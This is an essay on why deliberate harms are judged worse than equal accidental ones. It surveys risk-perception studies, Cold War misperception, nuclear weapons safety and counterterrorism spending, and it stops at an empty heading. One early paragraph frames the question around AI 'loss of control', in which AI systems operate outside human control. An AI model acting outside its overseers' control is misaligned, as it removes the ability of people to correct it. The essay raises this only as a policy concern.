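# Why intentional threats from adversaries feel worse than equivalent accidental harms

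## How reactions to equal harms came to be measured, 1969 to 2001

People often judge a harm to be worse when somebody meant it. A deliberate killing alarms them more than a fatal accident and draws more blame, and they often want more money spent on preventing the next one. Part of this reaction may be *extra weight on intent*, meaning a stronger reaction to a harm because someone meant it, with the size and probability of the harm held equal. That last condition is hard to meet because attacks usually differ from accidents in much besides intent, and we learned more from early research on risk about those other differences than about intent.

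Suppose two towns each have a tank of chlorine nearby. In the first town, there is a one in a thousand chance each year that a valve fails and the gas kills 50 people. In the second, the valves never fail, but there is a one in a thousand chance each year that somebody opens one in order to kill, and 50 people die. The *expected loss* is the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, added up over all outcomes. In each town it is 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 deaths a year, or an average of one death every twenty years. Anyone who cared only about expected loss would pay as much for a better valve in the first town as for a guard in the second, if each removed the whole risk.

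A harm is *intentional* when someone acts to cause it. It is *negligent* when nobody wants it but someone fails to take reasonable care, as when the operator of the tank skips inspections. It is *accidental* when human activity causes it despite reasonable care, and *natural* when no human act starts it, as when gas rises from a volcanic lake. These categories can overlap, as when an attacker walks in through a gate that a careless guard left open.

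Researchers have measured three reactions to such harms: how large people think the harm is, how much they blame whoever caused it, and how much they would pay to prevent it. Intent can change one of these reactions without changing the others. For example, someone might think the two gas clouds did equal damage and divide a safety budget evenly between the towns, but blame only the poisoner.

The question arises for AI because governments and companies must divide limited effort between *adversarial misuse*, in which a hostile state or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm, and *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside human control without anyone intending it. If intent alone makes misuse feel worse, loss of control may get less attention than its expected harm warrants.

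Departing from expected loss is not automatically a mistake. The usual standard of rational choice under risk is broader, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, give it as

EU(A) = Σ P(Eᵢ) U(Xᵢ)

Here A is a course of action, P(Eᵢ) is the probability of each event that might follow, and U(Xᵢ) is the value the decision maker puts on the result. Expected loss is the special case in which U counts only deaths. The general formula requires consistency, but it lets people treat a murder as a worse outcome than a fatal fall. The US National Academies chapter *Understanding Hazards and Risks* similarly notes that summary measures of risk simplify a mass of data but can dissatisfy people who believe it is especially important to avoid certain kinds of death.

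### Starr's accident records

Measurement began with Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wanted to know how much accidental death society accepts in return for a given benefit from technology. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances by trial and error, so an analyst could find them in historical records. This is the method of *revealed preferences*. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit from each of several activities, then compared risks people choose, such as skiing, with risks they do not choose, such as those of electric power.

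He concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The risk people accepted also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so they would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Later writers often cited these figures without Starr's own caveats, though the figures are weak evidence. Otway and Cohen reanalyzed his data in *Revealed Preferences* (1975). The curve for involuntary risks had four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no associated benefit, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When they fitted curves to the data by computer, voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit, and involuntary risk (leaving out natural hazards) with about the sixth. Curves that differ this much in steepness cross, so no single ratio separates them. Estimates of benefit could also differ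 widely. Starr put the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 a head, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the utilities' recorded output. They called any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative, though they granted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure seem to matter.

The term "voluntary" is also limited because it describes whether the person at risk chose that risk, without indicating whether anybody wanted the harm. It does not distinguish between the two chlorine towns, whose residents are all at risk without having chosen it. Starr set out to measure accidental deaths. When he discussed a war, he treated its risk much as he treated the risks of an industry, as something society weighs against an anticipated long-range benefit.

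### From ratings to a map of hazards

Three psychologists in Eugene, Oregon, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked people about risk directly. With two co-authors, they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risk and benefit of 30 activities and technologies, and the level of risk that would be acceptable for each. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) found that the participants thought most current risks were too high. This casts doubt on Starr's method, which assumes that society has already struck an acceptable balance between risk and benefit.

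Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, described how the ratings worked and compared several groups. Each person put the 30 items in order and gave the least risky a score of 10. An item that seemed 20 times as risky got 200. Besides League members, the raters included students, members of a business and professional association called the Active Club, and experts. Some of the resulting ranks, with 1 for the riskiest item, were:

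| Item | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Bicycles | 16 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that "risk" seems to have meant annual deaths to them. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. When the researchers asked lay people for annual deaths, they gave figures somewhat like the technical ones, so ignorance of the death tolls explains little of the gap. Lay people meant something more than annual deaths by "risky".

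People's sense of risk also reflected the potential for disaster. The researchers asked how much deadlier a disastrous year would be than an average one, and for nuclear power almost 40 per cent of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths. Over a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds against it of about 2,000,000 to 1 in a year with 100 reactors running. Those figures give an expected loss from that accident of less than two thousandths of a death a year. However, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) recounts that a review committee concluded the study had understated its margins of error, though the committee could not say by how much.

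To find out what else people had in mind, the researchers asked participants to rate each item on nine scales: whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are immediate, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether people can control it, whether it is familiar, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal.

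The nine scales overlap a good deal. Risks that people call voluntary they also tend to call controllable and well known. *Factor analysis* is a way of replacing many overlapping scales with a few, and it went like this. The researchers averaged the ratings across people, which gave a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each scale. They computed how closely each pair of columns rose and fell together. Then they looked for the weighted sum of columns that captured as much as possible of the difference between hazards, and for a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captured as much as possible of what was left. Last, they rotated these two axes so that each scale counted heavily on one axis and little on the other, which makes the axes easier to name. The position of a hazard on an axis is then

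F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

where each z is the hazard's distance from the average hazard on one scale, in standard deviations, and each w is the weight of that scale. Here is a cut-down example with invented numbers. Suppose that a hazard lies 2 standard deviations above average on felt dread, 1.5 on killing many at once and 1 on fatality, and that the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its score is 0.8 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 1.55, well out towards the frightening end.

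Two axes were enough to summarize the nine scales. The researchers named one *dread*, for the qualities that go with high perceived risk (catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable), and the other *unknown*, for risks that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Later studies with more hazards and 18 scales found the same two axes, and several added a third for the number of people exposed. Slovic published the best-known map of these axes, with 81 hazards, in *Science* in 1987.

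*Rating the Risks* placed nuclear power at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities, so it clearly belongs with the hazards that are both highly dreaded and highly unknown, such as radioactive waste and genetic engineering. People dread nerve gas and large dams but regard them as understood. In those years, microwave ovens and water chlorination were unknown but not dreaded, while bicycles and power mowers were neither unknown nor dreaded.

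The map was useful because the higher a hazard stood on the dread axis, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated, according to Slovic and colleagues. The unknown axis was much less closely related to these views, and experts' judgments of risk were not related to either axis.

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reanalysed 95 lay people's ratings of 30 hazards. Across the hazards, perceived risk correlated 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with the likelihood of death, but −0.05 with voluntariness, the variable Starr had favoured. When people were compared with one another on a single hazard, the average correlation between perceived risk and dread was only 0.19. Dread therefore helps explain why people worry more about nuclear power than about bicycles, but explains less about why one person worries more about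 nuclear power than another does. The ratings also leave it unclear whether dread raises perceived risk or the reverse, since someone who already thinks a hazard risky may describe it as dreadful for that reason.

### Small accidents as signals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. One industry source put the cost of the public reaction at up to $500 billion, which nobody could have predicted from the number of deaths.

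Analysts gave large accidents extra weight by counting an accident with N deaths as Nᵃ, with a greater than 1. If a is 1.5, one accident that kills 100 people counts as 1,000, while a hundred accidents that kill one person each count as 100 in total. This captures a dislike of deaths that happen together, but it gives no weight to an accident that kills no one. The three psychologists suggested that the method left out information, because an accident matters partly for what people learn from it about future accidents. They called this its *signal potential*.

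They tested the idea twice. In the first study, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Five came from familiar processes: a bus skidding on ice (27 deaths), a collapsed dam (40), two jumbo jets colliding on a runway (600), a hundred-year flood (2,700) and a meteorite hitting a stadium (4,000). The other five suggested a new or spreading fault: a partial reactor meltdown (1 death), botulism in a well-known brand of food (2), failed steering in a new car model (3), a mysterious illness among genetic engineers (10) and an engine falling off a jet at take-off (300).

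Ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths. The information that an accident carried, but not its death toll, affected ratings of how worried the women would be, how many people ought to hear of the accident, and how much effort and money should go into preventing another one. These results come from only 21 people and ten stories. Two of the five low-information events were natural while none of the others were, so some of the apparent reaction to information could be a reaction to human error.

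In the second, tidier study, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to consider an accident that kills one or two people in each of 30 activities. The students rated the accident's signal potential, meaning how far it would serve as a warning that similar or worse might follow. They also rated its seriousness, with deaths and damage held constant. The two ratings correlated 0.94, and a hazard's position on the two axes together predicted its signal potential almost as well (0.92). The same students gave both ratings, so a general impression of each hazard may have raised the first correlation. Even so, the students did not rate the accidents as equally serious, although the harms were equal by design.

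Signals matter for the two chlorine towns because a failed valve may show only that one valve was worn, whereas an attack shows that someone wants to kill the residents and has found a way. If the second town, after one attack, revises the chance of another from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 100, its expected loss rises from 0.05 deaths a year to 0.5. It then has good reason to spend more, even if nobody there puts extra weight on intent. Slovic and colleagues thought any reasonable planning analysis should include signal potential.

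### What the questionnaires left mixed together

None of the nine scales measured whether anyone intended the harm. Among the items in the table above, handguns come closest to a deliberate harm, and lay people and experts ranked them almost alike. But the item combines murders with suicides and accidents, and the yearly toll was high in any case, so the rankings are little evidence about the effect of intent. The larger map's entry for nerve gas covered accidents, not attacks. When the researchers proposed a finer study of railway mishaps, they listed the possible causes as mechanical failure, operator error, environmental problems such as mudslides, and unknown, but did not include sabotage.

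Work by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, described by Slovic and colleagues, hinted that the ready-made rating scales were missing something. Johnson and Tversky instead asked people how similar 18 hazards were to one another. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual risk characteristics were very different from theirs. The three formed part of a cluster that Johnson and Tversky named violent acts. People evidently sort hazards by something like hostile intent when they are free to choose the grounds, but this does not yet show that they give hazards more weight because of it. Slovic and colleagues warned that similarity judgments may reflect considerations with no bearing on risk. In another study, for example, people judged nuclear and non-nuclear electricity quite similar, perhaps only because both produce power.

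Research on how people estimate death tolls also covered homicide, and it found that people misjudged probabilities. *Facts vs. Fears* reviews studies in which people thought homicide was about as common a cause of death as stroke, though stroke killed about 11 times as many Americans. Two newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The paper leaves cause and effect open, since newspapers may follow public interest as well as shape it. Someone who wants more done about murder than about stroke may be wrong about how common each is. A researcher would have to make sure that people believe the two probabilities are equal before attributing that preference to intent.

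In *Risk within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) complained that society often gives too much weight to improbable but salient risks, and gave terrorist action and trace carcinogens as examples. Nobody intends a trace carcinogen to hurt anyone, so if the two risks belong together, rarity and vividness could account for much of the concern about terrorism, apart from any reaction to hostility.

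The list of things that a fair comparison must equalise is therefore long. Most of it comes from the questionnaire research. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a summary that Slovic reviewed, covers much of the same ground and mentions that people fear risks more when these are new, human-made or imposed on them. Applied to an attack and a fault, the list looks roughly like this:

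| Feature | How an attack tends to differ from a fault | What a fair comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and their clustering | Attackers may aim for many victims at once | The same toll, equally bunched or spread out |
| Believed probability | Violence gets more coverage and comes to mind more easily | A stated probability that people accept |
| Signal of more to come | The attacker may strike again or find imitators | The same chance of a repeat |
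| Dread | Attacks may bring more frightening ways to die | The same manner of death |
| Novelty | The method may be new and poorly understood | Equally familiar causes |
| Choice and control | Victims rarely accept the risk of an attack knowingly | The same people, with the same say |
| Benefit of the source | Faults arise in useful activities, and an attack offers its victims nothing | The same activity in both cases |
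| Effect of spending | A guard may only send the attacker elsewhere | The same number of deaths prevented for the money |

The chlorine towns meet only some of these conditions. The tank, gas and toll are the same in both, but the story leaves out whether the poisoner would try again, and readers are likely to assume an answer.

Slovic and colleagues proposed a method that could have separated these features. Researchers would invent hazards whose characteristics vary independently, so that a highly dreaded hazard is no more likely than any other to be new or to kill many people at once. They could even keep the description fixed and change only the hazard's name. Slovic and colleagues also recognized that some of the resulting combinations might not exist in reality and would be hard to judge. For example, it is hard to imagine an attack that is familiar, undreaded and certain never to recur.

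At the time of the September 2001 attacks, psychologists who studied risk had still said little about hostile intent itself. Speaking in Washington in April 2002, as the United States was increasing its counterterrorism budgets, Fischhoff described in *Assessing and Communicating the Risks of Terrorism* research that his field "could and, were we to be responsible, should apply" to the problem. Experiments that kept the damage fixed and varied only the intention came later still. They revealed *harm magnification*, in which people judge the same damage to be larger when someone caused it on purpose.

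## How Cold War officials judged enemy plans and their own accidents

Governments often have to guess whether an act was intentional, unlike the residents in the story of the two chlorine towns, who know whether a valve failed or somebody opened it. When a foreign aircraft crosses a border, officials must decide whether the crossing was deliberate before they can give the intent any weight. If they tend to mistake a rival's accidents for plans, they will see more intentional threats than there are, even if they weigh each threat sensibly once they have classified it.

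*Attribution bias* is the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character and one's own by circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even students who knew that the side had been assigned thought that someone who wrote a pro-Castro essay favoured Castro more than someone who wrote an anti-Castro one. The evidence for a contrast between oneself and others is weaker. Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies in 2006 and found almost no average difference between how people explain their own behaviour and other people's. The expected difference did appear for bad events, which Cold War officials often had to explain. It was reversed for good events, which looks more like self-flattery than a general rule about how people explain conduct.

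### Jervis on rivals who seem to plan everything

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that governments make a similar mistake about each other. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he proposed that decision-makers see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. He developed this and the paper's thirteen other hypotheses into a book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

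His explanation is mostly about what officials can observe. They know that their own policies come out of bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions. They see only the other government's finished action, so they look for a plan that would explain it, even though they know no such plan would explain their own policies. In the late 1880s, for example, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's conduct was official policy, so each grew more suspicious.

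Jervis also thought that officials overestimate their own influence on a rival's welcome acts but attribute harmful ones to the rival's motives. They overlook the possibility that the rival is reacting to them, often out of fear. The book adds that people at the time rarely give enough weight to chance and confusion, and Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis* quotes Jervis as saying the same of stupidity.

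The evidence is mainly historical, and Jervis chose the cases. He wrote that there "seem to be" more cases of statesmen wrongly suspecting a plot than of statesmen being lulled by an aggressor, but he did not count them. Some of his examples are of the second kind, such as Neville Chamberlain's slowness to recognise Hitler's aims. An early notice in The Wilson Quarterly praised the book but suggested that historians might prefer fewer cases in greater depth. Jervis also cited an experiment relevant to officials whose job is to look for threats. Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed ambiguous pictures to beginning and advanced police students, and the advanced students saw more violence in them. Jervis warned that this did not mean the advanced students were less accurate, since the experiment could not show whose reading was better.

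He also saw that suspicion can be reasonable even when it is usually wrong. Let p be the probability that an ambiguous act is hostile, H the cost of treating a hostile act as innocent, and F the cost of treating an innocent act as hostile. Suspicion has the lower expected cost when

pH > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + H)

If being caught unprepared would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, officials should prepare for hostility whenever its probability is above 10 per cent. They will then be wrong up to nine times in ten, even if they have judged everything correctly. They make the mistake Jervis described if they start to believe that the act was probably hostile because they have prepared as if it were. They may also underestimate the harm of a false alarm by overlooking that a rival who sees the preparations may become frightened and arm in turn.

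### Two airliners

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290. In a 1991 study, the political scientist Robert Entman compared how American news organisations covered the two events. He examined how much coverage they gave each one, whom they blamed, how far they encouraged readers to identify with the victims, what they called the act, and whether they treated it as typical of the country that did it.

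Entman found that the stories about the Korean airliner emphasised the moral bankruptcy and guilt of the Soviet Union, while those about the Iranian airliner played down guilt and dwelt on the difficulty of operating complex military technology. The Nation's *How the US Media Demonizes Iran* describes his study alongside these comparisons, in which the coverage figures are for the two weeks after each shooting:

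| | Korean Air Lines 007 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 269 | 290 |
| Pages in *Time* and *Newsweek* combined | 51 | 20 |
| Articles in *The New York Times* | 286 | 102 |
| A *Newsweek* headline | "Why Moscow did it" | "Why it happened" |
| Common terms in *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* | brutal, barbaric, deliberate, murderous | mistaken, tragic, understandable, justified |
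| Words for the dead | innocent human beings, loved ones | passengers, travellers |

The Nation's article is a polemic against American coverage of Iran, and it wrongly attributes the shooting down of the Iranian airliner to a US jet. An author can pick headlines to make a point, but coverage counts are harder to select that way. *Time* and *Newsweek* together gave the Korean airliner about two and a half times as many pages as the Iranian one, although slightly fewer people had died on it.

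The two *Newsweek* headlines match the pattern Jervis described, in which people explain a rival's act by its motive and their own side's act by its mechanism. However, the facts also differed, which gave American journalists other reasons to write differently about the two events. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had only a few minutes to identify an aircraft they took for an attacking fighter. The Soviet air defences had followed the Korean plane for much longer. Moscow at first denied knowing what had happened, then said the plane had been spying, and its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, indicated that the Soviets would do the same again, according to Time's *Turning on the Heat*. Washington also began with false statements, including that the airliner had been descending towards the ship, but it later expressed deep regret and paid $61.8 million to the victims'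 families. The Korean flight had left New York with many Americans aboard, including a member of Congress, which would have brought more American coverage whoever had fired.

Intent is hard to establish in both cases. Each crew fired on purpose, and each government said that its forces had mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. When the International Civil Aviation Organization reopened the Korean case in 1993 with Soviet tapes, it found that the air defence command had assumed the plane was an American reconnaissance aircraft but had not made every effort to check. That is far from a plan to murder 269 passengers, though it may well be worse than what the crew of the *Vincennes* did. Iran's government maintained that the Americans had shot down flight 655 intentionally, an explanation much like the one American papers had given for the Soviet act.

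Entman's study is good evidence that American journalists covered two shootings with similar death tolls differently, but much weaker evidence about why. Separating the effect of intent from that of loyalty would require at least four kinds of case: deliberate and mistaken killings by a rival, and deliberate and mistaken killings by one's own side. Entman had only one shooting by each side, and the two differed in other ways too. He also did not measure how much anyone would have spent to prevent either shooting.

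### Bombs that must always work and never go off

Officials had to weigh the risk of an enemy attack against the risk of accidents with their own nuclear weapons. They wanted a weapon that would always explode when the president ordered it and never otherwise. These goals conflict because any device that can stop an unwanted explosion can also stop one the president ordered.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between preventing accidental explosions and having bombs that work in war. Suppose a bomb has four safety devices, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an accident and a 1 in 100 chance of jamming in war. If the devices fail independently, all four will fail in only one in 100 million accidents (0.01⁴), and the bomb will work in war 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴). A fifth device would make an accidental explosion another hundred times less likely, but it would jam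 in about 1 per cent of the bombs that would otherwise have worked.

Crews originally kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until they armed it, but in the late 1950s the United States adopted weapons with the core permanently inside. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes documents in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed to "four separate control mechanisms" and called the risk of an inadvertent explosion a "negligible factor". An officer who briefed President Eisenhower said the probability "approaches zero".

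On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), an explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. The break-up pulled out safing pins that a crew member normally had to remove, which started the arming sequence in both bombs. The first bomb's parachute opened and the bomb completed most of the remaining steps, but the crew's arming switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb fell freely, so its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts it needed to explode.

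The calculation above fails here because it assumed that the devices fail independently, whereas one crash disabled several of them together. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, wrote in 1969 that three of the four safety devices on one bomb had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He complained that only a simple low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a catastrophe. The laboratory's 1961 report can support a calmer reading, since the switch on the first bomb worked as designed. But the second bomb shows how easily the crash could have turned the first bomb's switch as well.

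The bomber was in the air because the Air Force kept some nuclear-armed B-52s flying at all times, so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy every bomber on the ground. Other bombers crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and the Pentagon ended the flights only after the Thule crash. A nuclear war would have killed far more people than an accidental explosion, so the decision to keep flying does not by itself show that officials feared the enemy too much and their own accidents too little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the flights reduced the yearly chance of a war that would kill 50 million people by one in a million, and added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50,000. The flights would then prevent an expected 50 deaths a year and cause an expected 50. A general who cared only about the number of deaths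 could have favoured the flights if he thought they reduced the chance of war by slightly more than that, and nobody had a reliable estimate of either probability.

Safety and readiness did not always conflict. In 1959, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, called the chance of an accidental explosion "extremely remote" and asked for a balance between safety and quick reaction. Among other things, he disliked the lanyards that crews used to pull out the safing pins. When the aircraft broke up at Goldsboro, those lanyards pulled the pins out, so Power's proposal, made for operational reasons, would have removed a hazard.

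### Locks and close calls

The dispute over locks on warheads was mainly about deliberate acts by people on one's own side. A *permissive action link* is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher authority. It guards against a rogue officer, an allied unit that acts alone or a thief, but does little about a fire or a crash. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Commanders worried that a lock might jam or that the code might not arrive during an attack, and the Navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

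A coded lock against misuse came within eighteen months of the Goldsboro crash, whereas the government adopted a numerical standard for accidental explosions only after a review in the late 1960s. Officials might have given extra weight to intent, but the gap might equally reflect the politics of sharing bombs with allies, or that engineers found a lock easier to build than a bomb that would survive any crash. Many commanders resisted the locks too, so they cannot simply have been more willing to accept safeguards against deliberate acts.

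*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, offers an explanation of weak accident prevention that does not depend on intent. Sagan tested two theories against declassified records. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if their leaders put safety first, add backups and learn from mistakes. The other, proposed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene, and that backups can make things worse. Sagan found more close calls than the first theory would predict. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong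 alarm, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

The guard had mistaken an animal for a saboteur, and the alarm meant to prevent sabotage created the danger. Sagan also argued that military organisations learned too little from such episodes because officers had reasons to conceal them or present them as successes. Critics can reply that someone stopped the aircraft and that no accidental war happened. The records do not show how much of that was due to good safeguards and how much to luck.

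Accidents did get attention, sometimes at high levels. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy, said that a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". The review after the crashes of the 1960s set a limit of one in a million a year on the risk of an accidental explosion, for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. But in the mid-1970s, experts at Sandia found they could not calculate the risk for some kinds of accident, and named four weapons that needed urgent review. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons remained a concern.

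The United States and the Soviet Union also signed an agreement on nuclear accidents, on 30 September 1971. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war, and to give advance notice of missile launches beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement suggests that officials in both countries worried about accidents as well as hostile plans.

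Part of the danger, though, was that one side would see a plan where there was none. A 1959 Sandia study warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". The attribution bias Jervis described therefore makes accidents more dangerous, because an accident may provoke the same response as an attack. Officials who know this have a reason to spend more on preventing accidents.

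### Do officials react differently from the public?

Jervis and Sagan wrote about officials, while experiments on judgment mostly recruit students or members of the public. To test whether this matters, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, published a review in 2022 of 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Each experiment gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the material and measured the effect on their answers. After Kertzer corrected for the number of tests, the effect among elites differed significantly from the effect among the public in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12 per cent.

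That suggests that officials react much as other people do. But in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) pointed out that the comparison counts as agreement even if a change affects neither group. Only 28 of the changes had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. Where both groups reacted, their reactions differed significantly 63 per cent of the time. Guntermann and Lenz thought there were too few cases for strong conclusions, and selecting significant results also favours large effects, whose differences are easier to detect. They did confirm that the two groups gave similar answers when nothing was varied, with a correlation of 0.86 to 0.87.

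These experiments provide very little evidence about intent. Those that Guntermann and Lenz describe vary things such as newspaper opinion articles and candidates' support for political violence, but none keeps a harm the same and varies only whether someone meant it. More recently, Peez, a researcher in Frankfurt, ran a paired experiment with 253 US executive staffers about Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which everyone already knew was deliberate. A study of judges and attorneys provides closer evidence about other professionals, and recent work examines how national security practitioners rank the risks of AI. To isolate intent in foreign policy, researchers could tell two groups of officials about the same fire at a radar station, with the same damage and the same chance of another fire, but tell one group that a cable had overheated and the other that a foreign agent had lit it.

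## Counterterrorism spending set against accident prevention, 2001 to 2022

Budgets are good evidence of how officials weigh one danger against another, because money spent on one cannot be spent on the other. The United States rapidly increased its counterterrorism spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, then studied for more than a decade whether the increase was worth it, and concluded that most of it was not. Their case against the spending is fairly strong, but it is much weaker as evidence that the spending rose because the threat was intentional.

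### Spending and deaths

*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reports that federal spending on homeland security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. Adjusted for inflation, annual spending was $50 billion higher. Domestic counterterrorism intelligence added about $15 billion and state and local governments about $10 billion, bringing the total increase to $75 billion a year. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) puts annual spending before the attacks at about $25 billion, so the total had roughly quadrupled. None of these figures includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

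Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, compared deaths from terrorism with deaths from other causes. Their figures for the United States include these:

| Cause | Period | Deaths | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2007 | 119,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Traffic accidents | 2008 | 37,261 | 1 in 8,200 |
| Homicide | 2006 | 14,180 | 1 in 22,000 |
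| Industrial accidents | 2007 | 5,657 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2003 | 320 | 1 in 950,000 |
| Home appliances | Yearly average | 200 | 1 in 1,500,000 |
| Terrorism | 2001 | 2,982 | 1 in 101,000 |
| Terrorism | 1970 to 2012 | 3,292 | 1 in 4,000,000 |

The year 2001 accounts for nine-tenths of the terrorism deaths in the 43-year record. In a chapter for the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2022), Mueller wrote that since the September 11 attacks, Islamist extremists had killed about five people a year in the country, and far-right and racist terrorists seven or eight. He put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack over that period at 1 in 80 million, although those counts add up to about a dozen deaths a year, which would make it closer to 1 in 25 million. Even at that higher risk, an American was about 3,000 times more likely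 to die in traffic.

Total spending on accident prevention is harder to work out, because carmakers and employers pay for much of it when they follow safety rules. Analysts therefore compare what different measures cost per life saved. In 2010 dollars, the American rules on seat belts and air bags cost about $140,000 per life saved, and a later rule on rear seat belts cost $5.4 million. According to Mueller and Stewart, regulators are generally very reluctant to spend more than $10 million per life saved.

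In *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* (2008), Stewart and Mueller estimated the same figure, the cost per life saved, for counterterrorism. They counted only the increase in federal spending, then $32.1 billion a year, and divided it by three guesses at the number of lives it saved annually. Terrorists had killed an average of 104 people a year in the United States from 1970 to 2001. If the new spending halved that toll, it saved 52 lives a year at $617 million each. If it ended terrorism altogether, it saved 104 at $309 million each. Their most generous guess was 500 lives a year, which assumed that the spending had prevented another attack like those of September 2001 within six years. Even then, each life saved cost $64 million.

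They were less careful about smoke alarms. They quoted an estimate that alarms cost $200,000 for each *year of life* saved, but treated it as the cost of saving a whole life and concluded that $178 million could prevent 890 deaths a year. If each person saved would live another 40 years, alarms cost $8 million per life, and preventing 890 deaths would cost about $7 billion. Smoke alarms still save lives at a much lower cost than counterterrorism, which costs $64 million per life, but the difference is a factor of eight rather than several hundred.

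### Pricing a small reduction in risk

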